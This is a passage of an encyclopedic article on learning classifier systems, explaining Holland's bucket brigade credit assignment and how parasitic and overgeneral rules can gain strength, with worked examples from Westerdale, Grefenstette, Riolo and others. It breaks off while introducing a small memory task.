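# Parasitic and overgeneral rules in learning classifier systems

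## Learning classifier systems and the bucket brigade

A learning classifier system is a computer program that learns by trial and error, using a population of if-then rules. The rules compete to act, the program scores them by the reward their actions earn, and an evolutionary procedure breeds new rules from those with the best scores. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed the idea in 1976, and he and Judith Reitman described the first working version in 1978.

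In the design that became standard, a rule that acts gives part of its score to the rules that prepared the way for it, and its own score is replenished by the rules that act next or by reward from the outside world. Holland expected useful rules to build up high scores and useless ones to lose theirs. Yet some rules gained high scores while contributing nothing, or while giving the wrong answer in many of the cases they covered. The puzzle is how a system that scores its rules this way can keep, and even multiply, rules that do not help it.

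The rules are short strings of symbols, each stored with numbers that the program updates. Researchers in the field use the economic terms "paying" and "bidding" for the program's additions to and subtractions from these numbers.

### Rules, messages and bids

Holland and Burks (1989) describe the components of a classifier system in the patent *Method of controlling a classifier system*. The system represents all information as messages, which are binary strings of one fixed length. A rule (Holland's word is "classifier") has a condition, an action and a stored number called its strength. The condition is a string as long as a message, written in three symbols (0, 1 and the wildcard #). A 0 or a 1 matches only itself, while # matches either. The condition 1#1 therefore fits only the messages 101 and 111, and each further wildcard doubles the number of messages a condition fits. A rule is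 general if its condition has many wildcards and specific if it has few.

The action is usually a string in the same three symbols, but a # in the action copies the bit at that position in the matching message. For example, a rule with the condition 00### and the action 11### produces the message 11101 when it matches 00101. Rules can also have two conditions, both of which must hold. The second may be negated, so that it holds only when no message matches it.

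The system keeps its messages on a message list, which Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in a retrospective on Holland's work, describe as its short-term memory. On every cycle, detectors add one or more messages describing the state of the outside world. The program compares every rule with every message, and the rules that find a match form the match set. These rules bid, and the winners post their messages, which replace the old contents of the list. Some of the new messages drive effectors, the devices through which the system acts on the world. Because a rule can respond to the world, to a message another rule posted on the previous cycle, or to both, rules can form sequences in which each sets up the next.

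Without bidding, every matching rule would fire. But the list has limited room and rules may call for incompatible actions, so the program has to choose among them. In Holland's 1985 account, the highest bidders win. The patent's preferred method is a weighted lottery, in which a higher bid gives a rule a better chance but low bidders still win occasionally.

### Breeding single rules and breeding rule sets

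Bidding only sorts existing rules. To find new ones, the system runs a genetic algorithm, Holland's better-known invention, which imitates natural selection. It chooses two parent rules, with stronger rules more likely to be chosen, cuts both strings at the same point and swaps the tails. Cutting the conditions 01#10 and 1##0# after the third symbol, for example, produces 01#0# and 1##10. Occasional random mutations change single symbols. The offspring replace existing rules, and weak rules are the most likely to be replaced. Over many rounds, fragments of strong rules should spread through the population in new combinations.

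Breeding single rules, each with its own score, is called the Michigan approach, after Holland's university. A rival approach, which Stephen Smith and Kenneth De Jong worked on at the University of Pittsburgh, breeds complete lists of rules. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) compares the two, using Smith's system LS-1 as the Pittsburgh example. LS-1 runs a whole list on the task, gives the list one score, and breeds lists in proportion to their scores. Crossing the lists (A, B, C, D, E) and (a, b, c, d, e) may give (A, B, c, d, e) and (a, b, C, D, E), and a cut inside a rule can also make a new rule. The method worked on maze tasks, and LS-1 also played poker successfully against a version of an earlier poker program.

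The difference matters for free-riding rules. In LS-1, a useless rule receives no credit of its own and can survive only if the list containing it does well. The drawback, as Grefenstette points out, is that LS-1 has no direct way to learn how useful an individual rule is. Michigan systems keep an estimate of each rule's usefulness, so their handling of free-riding rules depends on whether that estimate is accurate.

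### Paying the rules that set the stage

Assigning credit to rules is hard because rewards come late. Grefenstette gives the example of a lost chess game, in which the move just before checkmate is seldom to blame and the decisive mistake may have come many moves earlier. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. Holland drew on the work of Arthur Samuel, whose 1959 checkers program adjusted its estimate of a position using estimates it made later in the game.

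*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) reconstructs how Holland and Reitman's first system, CS-1 ("Cognitive System Level 1"), handled delayed rewards. CS-1 kept a record of every rule that had supplied an action since the last reward. When the next reward came, it adjusted each recorded rule's prediction of the reward from using that rule. The prediction stayed the same or rose if it was no higher than the actual reward, and fell sharply if it was too high. CS-1 also scaled the reward down for some rules, depending on how long before the reward they had acted. After every ten rewards, the genetic algorithm bred new rules, using predicted reward as the measure of fitness.

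The test was a small maze with seven locations, two possible actions and two kinds of reward. CS-1 learned it, and a system trained on it then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained one did. But Bull also reports that the breeding tended to converge on a single general rule, and that CS-1 kept the two rules it needed, one for each direction, only because it bred the rules for each action separately.

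Rewarding rules at the end of an episode has its own difficulties, because the system must remember which rules acted, possibly over a long stretch, and decide where each episode begins and ends. Grefenstette, who formalised a version of the method as the profit-sharing plan, illustrates the problem of episode boundaries with chess. If the program receives a small reward in mid-game and that reward closes the episode, a rule that fired earlier gets no share of the reward for the eventual win it helped to prepare.

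In 1980 Holland replaced the record-keeping with a chain of local payments, which he named the bucket brigade after the lines of people who pass water towards a fire. His fullest short account of it is *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, the opening paper in the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985), edited by Grefenstette. The scheme treats each rule as a middleman that buys from its suppliers, the rules whose messages it uses, and sells to its consumers, the rules that use its own message.

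A rule C that finds a match at time t makes the bid

bid(C, t) = c × r(C) × s(C, t)

Here s is the rule's strength, r is its specificity and c is a constant well below 1, for which Holland gives 1/4 and 1/8 as examples. The bid includes specificity on the broad assumption that a rule is more likely to be relevant to the current situation if its condition demands more information. Holland counts the positions that are not wildcards, whereas Bull uses the fraction of positions that are not wildcards. The fraction is easier to work with, because if specificity were a count and c were 1/8, a rule with eight specified positions would bid its entire strength.

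If C wins, it loses its bid:

s(C, t+1) = s(C, t) − bid(C, t)

The program divides that amount equally among C's suppliers. If n rules sent messages that satisfied C, each supplier C′ gains

bid(C, t) / n

On the next step C becomes a supplier and collects from any winning rule that uses its message. Losing bidders pay nothing. When a reward arrives from the environment, all the rules active then split it equally, in addition to whatever their consumers pay them. Bull notes that Holland changed this in a 1986 paper, giving the reward to the rule behind the system's last output instead of splitting it among all the message-posting rules.

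The bucket brigade needs no memory longer than one step and no marker for the end of an episode. A rule keeps or gains strength if its average income when it fires at least covers its bids. That income depends on the strength of its consumers, whose income depends on the strength of theirs, and so on to a rule that the environment pays. Holland claimed that a rule's profits would therefore depend on its belonging to sequences that lead to reward.

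### A chain of three rules

Suppose that messages have five bits and that the detectors post 00101. Three rules form a chain:

- Rule A: if 00###, post 01000.
- Rule B: if 01###, post 10000.
- Rule C: if 10###, post 11000, which makes an effector act and brings a reward of 50.

Each condition specifies two of its five positions, so its specificity is 2/5. With c = 1/4, each rule bids a tenth of its strength. All three rules start with a strength of 100, and no other rule competes with them.

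On the first run, A bids 10. The message it matched came from the detectors, so no rule collects the payment. B fires next and pays 10 to A, then C fires and pays 10 to B, and the environment pays C 50. A and B have each paid 10 and received 10, so only C has gained, and its strength is now 140.

On the second run C bids 14, a tenth of its new strength. B pays 10, receives 14 and rises to 104. A still breaks even, because B bid before its strength rose. On the third run B bids 10.4, and A, the first rule in the sequence, gains strength for the first time, by 0.4.

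| Runs completed | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 4 | 101.5 | 120.9 | 237.6 |
| 5 | 103.4 | 132.6 | 263.8 |

Credit moves back one link per repetition, so a rule n steps before the end first receives some of the reward after about n repetitions. It takes longer to receive a substantial amount. If the runs continue, C passes 300 on the seventh run, B on the seventeenth and A on the twenty-seventh.

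The strengths of all three rules approach 500. C's strength stops growing when its bid, a tenth of its strength, equals the reward of 50. B receives C's bid and A receives B's, so their strengths also settle at 500. Grefenstette proved that in a simplified system where every rule bids the same fraction of its strength, all the rules in a chain are equally strong at equilibrium. He added that real systems will seldom be at equilibrium, since rewards vary and one rule may belong to several chains. Where the expected reward is fairly steady, the strengths still move towards a common level.

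The profit-sharing plan reaches the same level more directly. It collects one bid from each rule that fired in the episode and pays each a fixed fraction of the final reward. To make the cases comparable, suppose each rule receives 50. Then A, B and C each have a strength of 140 after the first run and 176 after the second, and all pass 300 on the seventh. This older method is faster for a short chain with a clear end, but the bucket brigade does not need episode boundaries or records of which rules fired.

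Holland knew about the delay but thought it less serious than it looked, because some rules could act as bridges. His example is a plan for going home. The steps vary from day to day, depending on where the car is parked and what errands there are, but one general "going home" rule stays active throughout. It is active when the reward arrives, so it gains strength at once. If the plan's first rule sends a message that the "going home" rule uses, the first rule receives a larger payment the next time, however many steps lie between them. This solution depends on the system finding such a bridging rule. That rule also receives its share for being active when the reward arrives, whether or not it helped to produce the reward.

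Forrest and Mitchell see the bucket brigade as a forerunner of temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction using the next one. Grefenstette had already noted the similarity in 1988, but he also noted that the temporal-difference methods he considered assign a value to each state of the world, while the bucket brigade assigns a strength to each rule. Storing strengths by rule saves memory, because there are usually far too many states to list. But a rule with wildcards has only one strength for all the states it matches.

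### One number with two jobs

A rule's strength is primarily a forecast. In *Classifier Systems that Learn Internal World Models*, Booker (1988) describes the rules of most classifier systems as gaining strength in proportion to the reward expected from the sequences in which they take part. Under the profit-sharing plan, strength predicts the reward at the end of the episode. Grefenstette showed that under the bucket brigade, it predicts the amount the rule will receive on the next step, from whichever rule or reward comes next. The system uses this forecast, weighted by specificity, to decide which rule acts.

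A rule's strength is also its fitness. Holland and Burks state that a change in strength alters both what a rule can bid and the chance that the genetic algorithm will choose it as a parent. Using one number for both purposes is simple, and it makes sense if high income is a good sign of usefulness.

The two jobs can conflict even when every rule's strength is accurate. Suppose a second chain is like the first, except that it serves a different situation and ends in a reward of 10, the best available there. Its rules settle at a strength of 100. Those strengths are perfect forecasts, and the system needs the rules whenever that situation comes up, but a genetic algorithm that selects parents in proportion to strength will pick them a fifth as often as the rules of the richer chain. Bull notes that this bias is counteracted because rules active together split their income. Crowding therefore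 makes a profitable niche less profitable, and the population can in principle hold several useful kinds of rule at once.

The timing of the genetic algorithm also causes trouble. Suppose it runs after every ten rewards, as it did in CS-1. After ten runs of the first chain, C has a strength of about 360 and A about 128. The chain cannot work without A, yet C is nearly three times as likely to become a parent, and A is more likely than C to be deleted.

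The bucket brigade rates rules by their average reward, so it does not distinguish a consistent rule from an erratic one with the same average. Suppose one rule receives 100 on half the occasions when it fires and nothing on the others, while another receives 50 every time. If both bid a tenth of their strength, both strengths hover around 500, though the first varies more. The first rule may well be acting wrongly half the time, and CS-1 would have penalized it heavily each time it predicted too high a reward. Bull judges, with hindsight, that the change to rating rules by average reward was perhaps the most significant difference between the two designs.

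A rule's strength also does not record where its income came from. A payment from a later rule adds to an earlier rule's strength in the same way whether the earlier rule brought about the situation the later one needed or merely sent it a message. Holland saw that a rule might earn payments merely by sending messages, but he argued that such a rule would eventually lose its strength.

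## Can a rule live off another rule's success? Theory, 1985–1989

Holland's argument is about rules with two conditions. The first matches messages from the environment, and the second matches messages from other rules. Suppose one such rule, the consumer, earns a reward if it fires while the environment is in a suitable state. To fire, it also needs a message from another rule.

Two rules send that message. The stage-setting rule also acts on the environment, putting it into the state the consumer needs. The parasite rule does nothing to bring about that state. Holland describes it as attempting to "parasitize" the consumer.

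Holland thinks this cannot last because the parasite pays a bid every time it fires. If the environment is in the wrong state on the next step, the consumer's first condition fails, so the consumer does not fire and the parasite gets nothing back for its bid. Holland concludes that these losses will eventually reduce the parasite's strength until it can no longer compete. In brackets, he mentions a "more interesting case", in which the stage-setting rule and the parasite fire at the same time, but he does not pursue it.

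### How far a parasite's strength falls

Holland gives no figures for the parasite, but his formulas are enough to work them out. The calculation below is not in his paper.

Let s be the parasite's strength and b the fraction of it that the parasite bids. After the parasite fires, the consumer fires with probability p. The consumer bids B and splits that bid equally among n suppliers. Each time the parasite fires, its strength therefore changes on average by

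pB/n − bs

The change is zero when

s = pB/(nb)

The parasite loses less as it weakens, because it bids a fixed fraction of its remaining strength. Its strength moves towards the level at which its bids match its occasional income, then hovers around that level. The strength falls to zero only if the consumer never fires after the parasite.

In this example, the consumer is the last rule in the three-rule chain described earlier, which has a strength of 500 and bids 50. A stage-setting rule that is its only supplier also settles at 500. If a parasite bids a tenth of its strength and the environment happens to be in the right state 60% of the time, the parasite settles at 0.6 × 50 / 0.1 = 300. If it starts at 500, it loses 20 on average the first time it fires, is down to about 370 after ten firings, and levels off at 300. If it starts at 100, it gains strength and rises toward 300.

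| Case | p | n | Fraction bid | Average income per firing | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-setting rule alone | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 50 | 500 |
| Parasite alone | 0.6 | 1 | 1/10 | 30 | 300 |
| More general parasite alone | 0.6 | 1 | 1/20 | 30 | 600 |
| Stage-setting rule and parasite together | 1 | 2 | 1/10 | 25 each | 250 each |
| Stage-setting rule and three parasites together | 1 | 4 | 1/10 | 12.5 each | 125 each |

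Whether a strength of 300 is low enough to make the parasite harmless depends on its rivals and on how the system chooses between them. If the highest bidder always wins, a parasite bidding 30 loses to a stage-setting rule bidding 50, and Holland's conclusion holds. If the system instead chooses between the two by a lottery weighted by their bids, the parasite wins three times in eight on average. If the system has not yet found a stage-setting rule for that situation, the parasite may have no serious rival.

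The genetic algorithm selects parents from the whole population, so a parasite also competes with rules in other chains. A parasite with a strength of 300 is three times as likely to be a parent as a useful rule with a strength of 100 in a less profitable chain. A more general parasite is even more likely to breed. Under Holland's formula, halving a rule's specificity halves the fraction of its strength that it bids, so a parasite half as specific settles at a strength of 600. It still bids only 30 and loses the auction to the stage-setting rule.

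In the case that Holland set aside, the parasite has no losses. The stage-setting rule puts the environment into the right state every time, so the consumer always fires and divides its bid of 50 between the two rules. Both settle at a strength of 250, so their strengths don't show which rule put the environment into that state. Extra parasites reduce each rule's share. The stage-setting rule regains an advantage only if it sometimes fires alone. If it does so half the time, it settles at 375, while a parasite that never fires without it stays at 250.

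### Westerdale's three sequences

Holland also assumes that the consumer's conditions are accurate, meaning that it fires only in states where its action works. A parasite that leads to any other state therefore earns nothing. Tom Westerdale's *The Bucket Brigade is not Genetic*, in the same 1985 proceedings edited by Grefenstette, showed what can happen without that assumption.

Westerdale simplified the system because he found Holland's bidding much harder to analyse. His rules send no messages and make no bids, and only one rule fires at a time. Each rule has an availability, which determines its chance of firing when its condition holds, and a cash balance, which determines how fast its availability grows. A rule that fires pays a fixed proportion of its cash to whichever rule fired just before it, then adds any reward from the environment to its balance.

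In his example, the environment allows only three sequences of rules: hbc, dbe and dfg. Rule e earns a reward of 10 and the other rules earn nothing. The sequences hbc and dbe are equally common. Once the balances have settled, the payments work out as follows:

1. Rule e receives 10 each time it fires, so it pays 10 to b. Rules c and g earn nothing and have nothing to pay.
2. Half the time, e comes after b and pays it 10. The other half, c comes after b and pays it nothing. Rule b therefore receives 5 on average, and it pays 5 to whichever rule came before it.
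3. Rule b always comes after h, so h receives 5 every time.
4. Either b or f comes after d. Rule b pays 5, but f pays nothing because it receives nothing from g. Rule d therefore receives less than 5 on average.

So h, which never leads to a reward, receives more than d, which begins the only rewarding sequence. If all three sequences are equally common, a case that Westerdale does not work out, d receives 2.5 on average. The rewards that actually follow each rule average 0 for h and 5 for d. When each sequence runs once, the only reward from the environment is 10 for dbe, and h receives half of it.

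Further experience does not correct this. If hbc becomes more common, b's average income falls, but b then pays less to both d and h. Rule h collects b's payment every time it fires and d collects it only sometimes, so h never earns less than d on average. At best, f drops out and the two earn the same, even though choosing d would by then bring a reward of 10 every time and choosing h would bring nothing.

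The problem arises because b has a single balance for two situations that lead to different rewards. If separate rules covered these situations, the rule for the one after h would have nothing to pay, so h would earn nothing, while the rule for the one after d would pay 10. A rule that covers too much can therefore support a parasite earlier in the sequence, even though it fires and pays exactly as designed.

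### Safe schemes and payment for subgoals

Westerdale used the example to show that the bucket brigade is not what he called "safe". The system's average reward per step depends on the availabilities of its rules, which the payment scheme keeps changing. A scheme is safe if its changes never lower the average reward in expectation, whatever the current availabilities are. Even under a safe scheme, the average reward can fall for a while by chance.

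His model of a safe scheme is an evolving population of long strings of rules. The system tests every string from the same starting state. It goes through the string in order, skipping any rule whose condition is not met, until a set number of rules have fired. The total reward determines how many offspring the string has. The system then breaks all the strings into single rules and joins these at random to make the next generation. A theorem about natural selection by the geneticist R. A. Fisher guarantees that the expected change in average reward is never negative.

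Westerdale then looked for a scheme that had the same average effect but ran one rule at a time. Giving each reward to the last N rules that fired does not work by itself, because in the population of strings the skipped rules also share in a string's success. His correction applies to all the rules that could have fired when the rewarded rule did. After raising the rewarded rule's availability, the system scales down the availabilities of the whole group, including the rewarded rule, until their total returns to its previous value.

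In the version he thought most practical, a rule that fired z steps before a reward receives a fraction c^z of it, where c is slightly less than 1. This scheme approaches safety as c approaches 1. Like the profit-sharing plan, it credits a rule only for rewards that actually came after the rule fired.

The bucket brigade instead pays a rule for what Westerdale describes as achieving a subgoal. A later rule's condition specifies the states from which that rule is supposed to be able to obtain a reward. An earlier rule achieves the subgoal if it leads to one of those states, and it then receives a payment based on the later rule's past success. If the later rule's condition includes a state from which no reward is possible, the earlier rule still receives the full payment for reaching it.

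Westerdale compares the later rule to a routine in a computer program, and the earlier rule to a subroutine it calls to prepare its input. The bucket brigade rewards the subroutine for doing what was requested, even if the request was badly specified. The later rule gets a mild penalty for being eligible where it should not be. Under a safe scheme, the subroutine gets credit only if the reward arrives on that occasion.

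Westerdale also tried to turn the bucket brigade into an evolving population, to see whether the two differed only in how they were described. He could do it only by letting pieces of different strings swap places after testing, with each piece keeping its reward. A rule's reward then depended on what its successor had earned in a different test. Westerdale called this "crazy recombination", and a later variant "insane recombination". He admitted that he could not prove there was no more natural translation, but he doubted that there was one.

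### Grefenstette's comparison of the two payment schemes

Three years later, Grefenstette measured what payment for subgoals could cost. He also used a simple system in which one rule fires at a time and no rule depends on messages from others. Each rule bids the same fraction b of its strength, and a lottery weighted by the bids chooses which rule fires. The profit-sharing plan and the bucket brigade then differ in one term:

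Profit-sharing plan: new strength = s − bs + bR

Bucket brigade: new strength = s − bs + bs′

Here R is the reward at the end of the episode and s′ is the strength of the next rule to fire. The last rule in a bucket-brigade chain receives bR, since no rule comes after it. Because the environment gives only the fraction b of each reward, a rule that always leads to a reward of 1000 settles at a strength of 1000.

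Grefenstette's proof that all the rules in a chain reach equal strength follows from the second formula, in which a rule's strength stops changing only when s equals s′. The proof uses no information about what the rules do, so a rule that contributes nothing will reach the same strength as the others if the next rule in the chain always fires after it.

Grefenstette's example has ten states, which he suggests picturing as positions near the end of a game of Othello. An episode starts at random in state A or state B and lasts three moves. From A, rules R1, R3 and R6 lead to a decisive win worth 1000. From B, rule R2 fires first, and then the system must choose between R5 and R4. R5 is followed by R7 and a narrow win worth 300, while R4 is followed by R6 and a loss worth 0.

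Rule R6 is overgeneral because it recommends the same move in two positions, and the move wins in one and loses in the other. Grefenstette gave every rule a strength of 100, set b at 0.1, switched off the genetic algorithm and ran 1000 episodes under each scheme.

| Rule | Where it leads | Strength under profit-sharing | Strength under the bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1000 | 1000 | 648 |
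| R3 | 1000 | 1000 | 645 |
| R6 | 1000 or 0 | 999 | 531 |
| R2 | 300 or 0 | 299 | 567 |
| R4 | 0 | 4 | 644 |
| R5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R7 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Under the bucket brigade, R4 ends up more than twice as strong as R5, although R4 always leads to a loss. R4 gets its strength from R6, which gains strength on the winning route from A. R6 fires every time after R4, so R4 always receives strength from it and Holland's safeguard has no effect here.

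Under profit-sharing, the parasite R4 receives nothing and its strength collapses. The system then almost always chooses R5, so R6, the overgeneral rule that supported R4, hardly ever fires in the losing position. R6's strength, which had been too low, climbs to 999.

The average reward was 628 under profit-sharing and 526 under the bucket brigade, against a maximum of 650. These averages understate the difference at the one point where the system had a real choice, because every episode that begins in A earns 1000 under either scheme. If half the episodes began in each state, those from B averaged about 256 under profit-sharing and about 50 under the bucket brigade. Choosing between R4 and R5 with equal probability would have averaged 150.

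A genetic algorithm would probably make things worse. Grefenstette pointed out that if it used bucket-brigade strength, it would favour R4 over R7 as a parent and be more likely to delete R7, though he did not test this in the ten-state example. He also thought that the value of rewarding subgoals remained unclear, and that the profit-sharing plan might not work well in systems where many rules fire at once, because it assumes that each episode contains a single chain.

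### RUDI

The bucket brigade was still useful to Grefenstette because similar strengths under it can show which rules belong to the same chain, whereas strengths under the profit-sharing plan don't show this. He therefore built RUDI (for "rule discovery"), a system that used the strengths from both methods for different purposes.

RUDI breeds whole lists of rules, as Smith's LS-1 did, and scores each list by its average reward. Within a list, profit-sharing strength influences which rule fires. Just before two lists breed, the program sorts the rules in each by bucket-brigade strength, then rotates the list by a random number of places. Because breeding exchanges unbroken stretches of the lists, rules that work together are more likely to pass to the same offspring.

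The test was a grid of 288 states, with nine rows and 32 columns wrapped into a cylinder. Each episode started in the top row and took eight moves. On each move, the system could go left, straight on or right. The rewards in the bottom row ranged from 0 to 1000 and formed two peaks. An early mistake could make the best reward unreachable. From one corner, the system had to move right at least seven times out of eight to reach it.

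Grefenstette compared RUDI with four other systems and averaged the results over five runs. The best possible average was 1000, and moving at random earned 250.

| System | What it breeds | How it chooses which rule fires | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Single rules | Bucket-brigade strength | 468 |
| Profit-sharing plan | Single rules | Profit-sharing strength | 632 |
| LS-1.0 | Lists of rules | At random | 724 |
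| LS-1.5 | Lists of rules | Profit-sharing strength | 791 |
| RUDI | Lists sorted by bucket-brigade strength | Profit-sharing strength | 943 |

The first two rows compare credit assignment schemes most directly, since both systems bred single rules but used different kinds of strength. Profit-sharing did better by 164 points. Grefenstette warned that this result was not conclusive because it depended on settings, such as the bid fraction and population size, that researchers had little experience tuning. The chains were also long, and earlier studies had found that the bucket brigade performed poorly on chains of this length unless someone added bridging rules by hand.

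The systems that bred lists did better than those that bred single rules, but it is harder to say why, because they kept fifty lists of 64 rules each while the single-rule systems had at most 128 rules in total. The comparison between LS-1.5 and RUDI is clearer because they differed only in whether they sorted the lists by bucket-brigade strength, and sorting added 152 points. Bucket-brigade strength was therefore useful for grouping rules, even though it had been a poor guide to which rule should fire in the same task.

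### The case for keeping the bucket brigade

Westerdale had never been sure that the bucket brigade was a mistake. In his 1985 paper, he conceded that his analysis made it look "rather silly", but asked whether the fault lay in his simplified version or in the penalties he had added. He also wondered whether the safe schemes were the silly ones, because rewarding subgoals seemed a sensible way to reduce noise.

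Westerdale looked for a biological precedent and did not find a convincing one. A gene may help convert one substance into another very efficiently, but it gains little if the organism has no use for the product. Parasites that limit their own reproduction to keep a host alive seemed more promising, since in effect they pay the host. He suggested that groups of rules with different payment schemes might compete in the same way.

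A variation on his example illustrates the point about noise. Suppose the reward after rule b is either 10 or 0 with equal odds, whichever rule came before. A new rule that leads to b is worth 5. If the system credits the new rule with the actual reward each time, the rule receives 10 or 0, and after 25 firings its average will still typically be wrong by about 1. The bucket brigade gives it about 5 from the start, because b's balance already reflects all of b's past firings.

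Crediting the average is therefore correct when the outcome after b does not depend on how the system reached b. In Westerdale's original example the outcome does depend on how the system reached b, and the same averaging supports h.

He returned to the method's main weakness in *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade* (1989). According to his later description, the paper gave a simple explanation of the rules that profit from this bias, which he then called "cannibals". He later adopted the term "freeloaders", which he credits to David Goldberg, another researcher on genetic algorithms.

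Much later, Westerdale (2024) showed mathematically, in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, that a simplified bucket-brigade system changes just as an evolving population would, except that it responds to false rewards. These rewards make all the states that a given rule leads to look equally good, while keeping their average reward the same.

For the three sequences, this result means that the system behaves as if there were a bonus of 5 after h and b fire and a penalty of 5 after d and b fire. Since the real reward for e is 10, hbc and dbe both appear to be worth 5. Other sequences lose as much as the freeloader gains.

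The bias disappears if every state has its own rule, because no rule then averages over different states. Westerdale (2022), in *Bucket Brigade Convergence on Markov Chains*, proved that in this case the bucket brigade's estimates approach the correct values as the size of each adjustment shrinks towards zero. But such a system does not generalize, and as Westerdale notes, no learning system is big enough to keep track of every state.

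Westerdale accepts the bias because, without the averaging, a system would have to learn extremely slowly to keep chance results from misleading it. But the bias can let freeloaders drive a system's average reward steadily down. He writes that there are important ways to combat them, but that they generally do not go away.

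## Parasite rules in running systems, 1987–1994

Westerdale and Grefenstette had shown, in small examples with fixed rules, that a rule could gain credit from another rule's success. A working classifier system also has to discover its rules, and it may delete the rules at the start of a chain before any credit reaches them. Experiments on these difficulties began in 1987. By 1994 Robert E. Smith, an American engineer, had concluded that parasite rules were a fundamental obstacle for a system that has to develop its own internal messages.

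### How long credit takes to reach the first rule

Rick Riolo, who worked with Holland at Michigan, tested whether the bucket brigade moved strength along a chain as intended. His paper *Bucket Brigade Performance: I. Long Sequences of Classifiers* appeared in *Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1987), the proceedings of the second conference on the subject. Riolo used ready-made sequences of coupled rules, so he tested the payments but not the system's ability to discover chains.

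The payments moved strength back from the rules that the environment rewarded to the earlier rules that led to them. But when Riolo changed the environment so that a different sequence became better, the system needed a fairly large number of trials to shift strength to it.

In the three-rule chain described earlier, each extra link added ten runs to the time needed to reach a strength of 300. At that rate, the first rule in a chain of sixteen would need about 157 runs to reach that strength.

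Bridging rules, which Holland had proposed for this purpose, greatly reduced the number of runs. They also helped when two competing sequences shared a rule, the arrangement that had supported Grefenstette's parasite R4.

But if a useless rule also sends the message that activates a bridging rule, the bridging rule passes credit to the useless rule too. The shortcut can therefore speed up credit to a parasite as well as to the first useful rule.

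### Why early rules stay weak

Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg reviewed the field's difficulties in *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989). They noted that long chains of rules are fragile, because the rules near the start tend to stay weak and a system that deletes weak rules is liable to lose them.

Delay is part of the explanation. The other part is that strength can be lost on its way back along a chain. Many classifier systems take a small tax from every rule's strength, so that a rule that never fires cannot keep its initial strength forever. A rule also loses the strength it bids even when the next rule in the chain fails to fire.

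The size of these losses is easy to estimate. Suppose that a rule bids a fraction b of its strength, loses a further fraction t to tax on each run, and is followed by the next rule with probability p. If the next rule's strength is s′, the earlier rule settles at

s = s′ × p × b / (b + t)

Every link multiplies the strength by the same factor, so small losses compound. The figures below are for a chain of ten rules with b = 0.1.

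| Losses | First rule's strength as a share of the last rule's |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tax of 1% per run | 42% |
| Each link fails one time in ten | 39% |
| Both | 16% |

Taxes help remove useless rules that do nothing. They are less effective against parasites, which still gain strength, and they make it harder to keep the early rules of a long chain.

Long chains were still a recognised weakness two decades later. In *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*, Justin Smith (2008) used economics to analyse the bucket brigade as a market in messages. He found that when all the rules have the same attitude to risk, information about a price change weakens severely as it passes down the chain.

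The three-rule chain shows a mild version of this. Suppose all its strengths have settled at 500 and the reward then doubles to 100 for five runs before returning to 50. Rule C climbs to 705. B peaks at 596, eight runs after the reward returns to 50, and A peaks at 571 about ten runs after B does. By then C has fallen to about 531, so the temporary increase in reward has left the first rule in the chain stronger than the last.

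Justin Smith also uses an economics term, "risk neutrality", for the bucket brigade's failure to distinguish rules with steady income from rules with erratic income. This matters for parasites because erratic income may be the only sign in a rule's income record that it is not doing its job.

### Shorter chains and a hybrid scheme

In *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, Wilson (1987) proposed avoiding long chains of payments by changing the payment scheme and the way the system operates, so that rules would form a hierarchy of behaviours. Each module would need only a short chain of payments, although the full sequence of actions could be long.

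A sixteen-step task could consist of four modules of four steps each. The first rule in a four-rule chain passes 300 on the 37th run, compared with about the 157th for the first rule in a single chain of sixteen. The system still has to find a useful way to divide the task, and shorter chains do not stop a useless rule from earning payments within a module.

Another approach was to extend the bucket brigade. In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989) compared the original with two variants on simple maze problems. They tested both rules listed in advance and rules the system had to discover, which helps separate faults in credit assignment from faults in rule discovery.

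The variant that did better combined the bucket brigade with chunking, which joins rules into larger units, and a procedure called backwards averaging. Liepins and colleagues described their experiments as limited, and the improvement came from the whole combination, so how much each part contributed is unknown. They also tentatively likened the variant to Richard Sutton's Adaptive Heuristic Critic, a learning method that separates predicting future reward from choosing actions.

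### Discovering a chain in the first place

None of these schemes can reward a chain of rules until the chain exists. George Robertson and Riolo's *A Tale of Two Classifier Systems* (1988) describes two programs that they tested on predicting the next letter in a sequence. CFS-C ran on ordinary computers, and \*CFS was a version for a parallel machine, which made larger tasks practical.

Letter prediction is a convenient test because the experimenter can control how much memory it requires. If the sequence A, B, C repeats, the current letter is enough to predict the next one. If the sequence A, B, A, C repeats, B follows A half the time and C follows it the other half. To do better than chance after an A, the system needs a message left over from the letter before that A.

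Suppose one rule must post a message and another must read it. The first rule receives no reward for posting until the second exists, and the second cannot fire until the first has posted the message. If the message contains an arbitrary eight-bit label and the program chooses each rule's label at random, the labels match on average once in 256 attempts.

Riolo's programs could create coupled rules deliberately instead of relying on this coincidence. When two rules acted one after the other with good results, the program could make a linked pair in which the second responded to the first one's message. Riolo continued this work in *The Emergence of Coupled Sequences of Classifiers* (1989), which covered how chains arise as well as how strength moves along them.

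Coupling rules solves the problem of matching labels, but it does not establish that the first rule is useful. Two rules may fire in succession before a reward to which only the second contributed. The link between them then passes credit from the second rule to the first.

### A task that requires only memory

Robert Smith's *Memory Exploitation in Learning Classifier Systems* (1994) studies memory alone, using a problem whose only goal is to use memory effectively. In a maze or a letter sequence, a system can fail for many reasons. A classifier system suits this kind of study because its memory consists of simple messages, and the experimenter can watch which ones it comes to use and what they stand for.

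The genetic algorithm developed a fairly effective set of messages. But parasite rules also emerged, and Smith found that they directly limited the messages' effectiveness. He thought this might be inevitable in any system that has to evolve its own memory symbols.

A small invented task shows how the trouble can arise. It is simpler than a real experiment and leaves out the genetic algorithm at first. Each trial has two steps:

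1. A light comes on, red or green with equal probability. The system can post a message but cannot yet respond.
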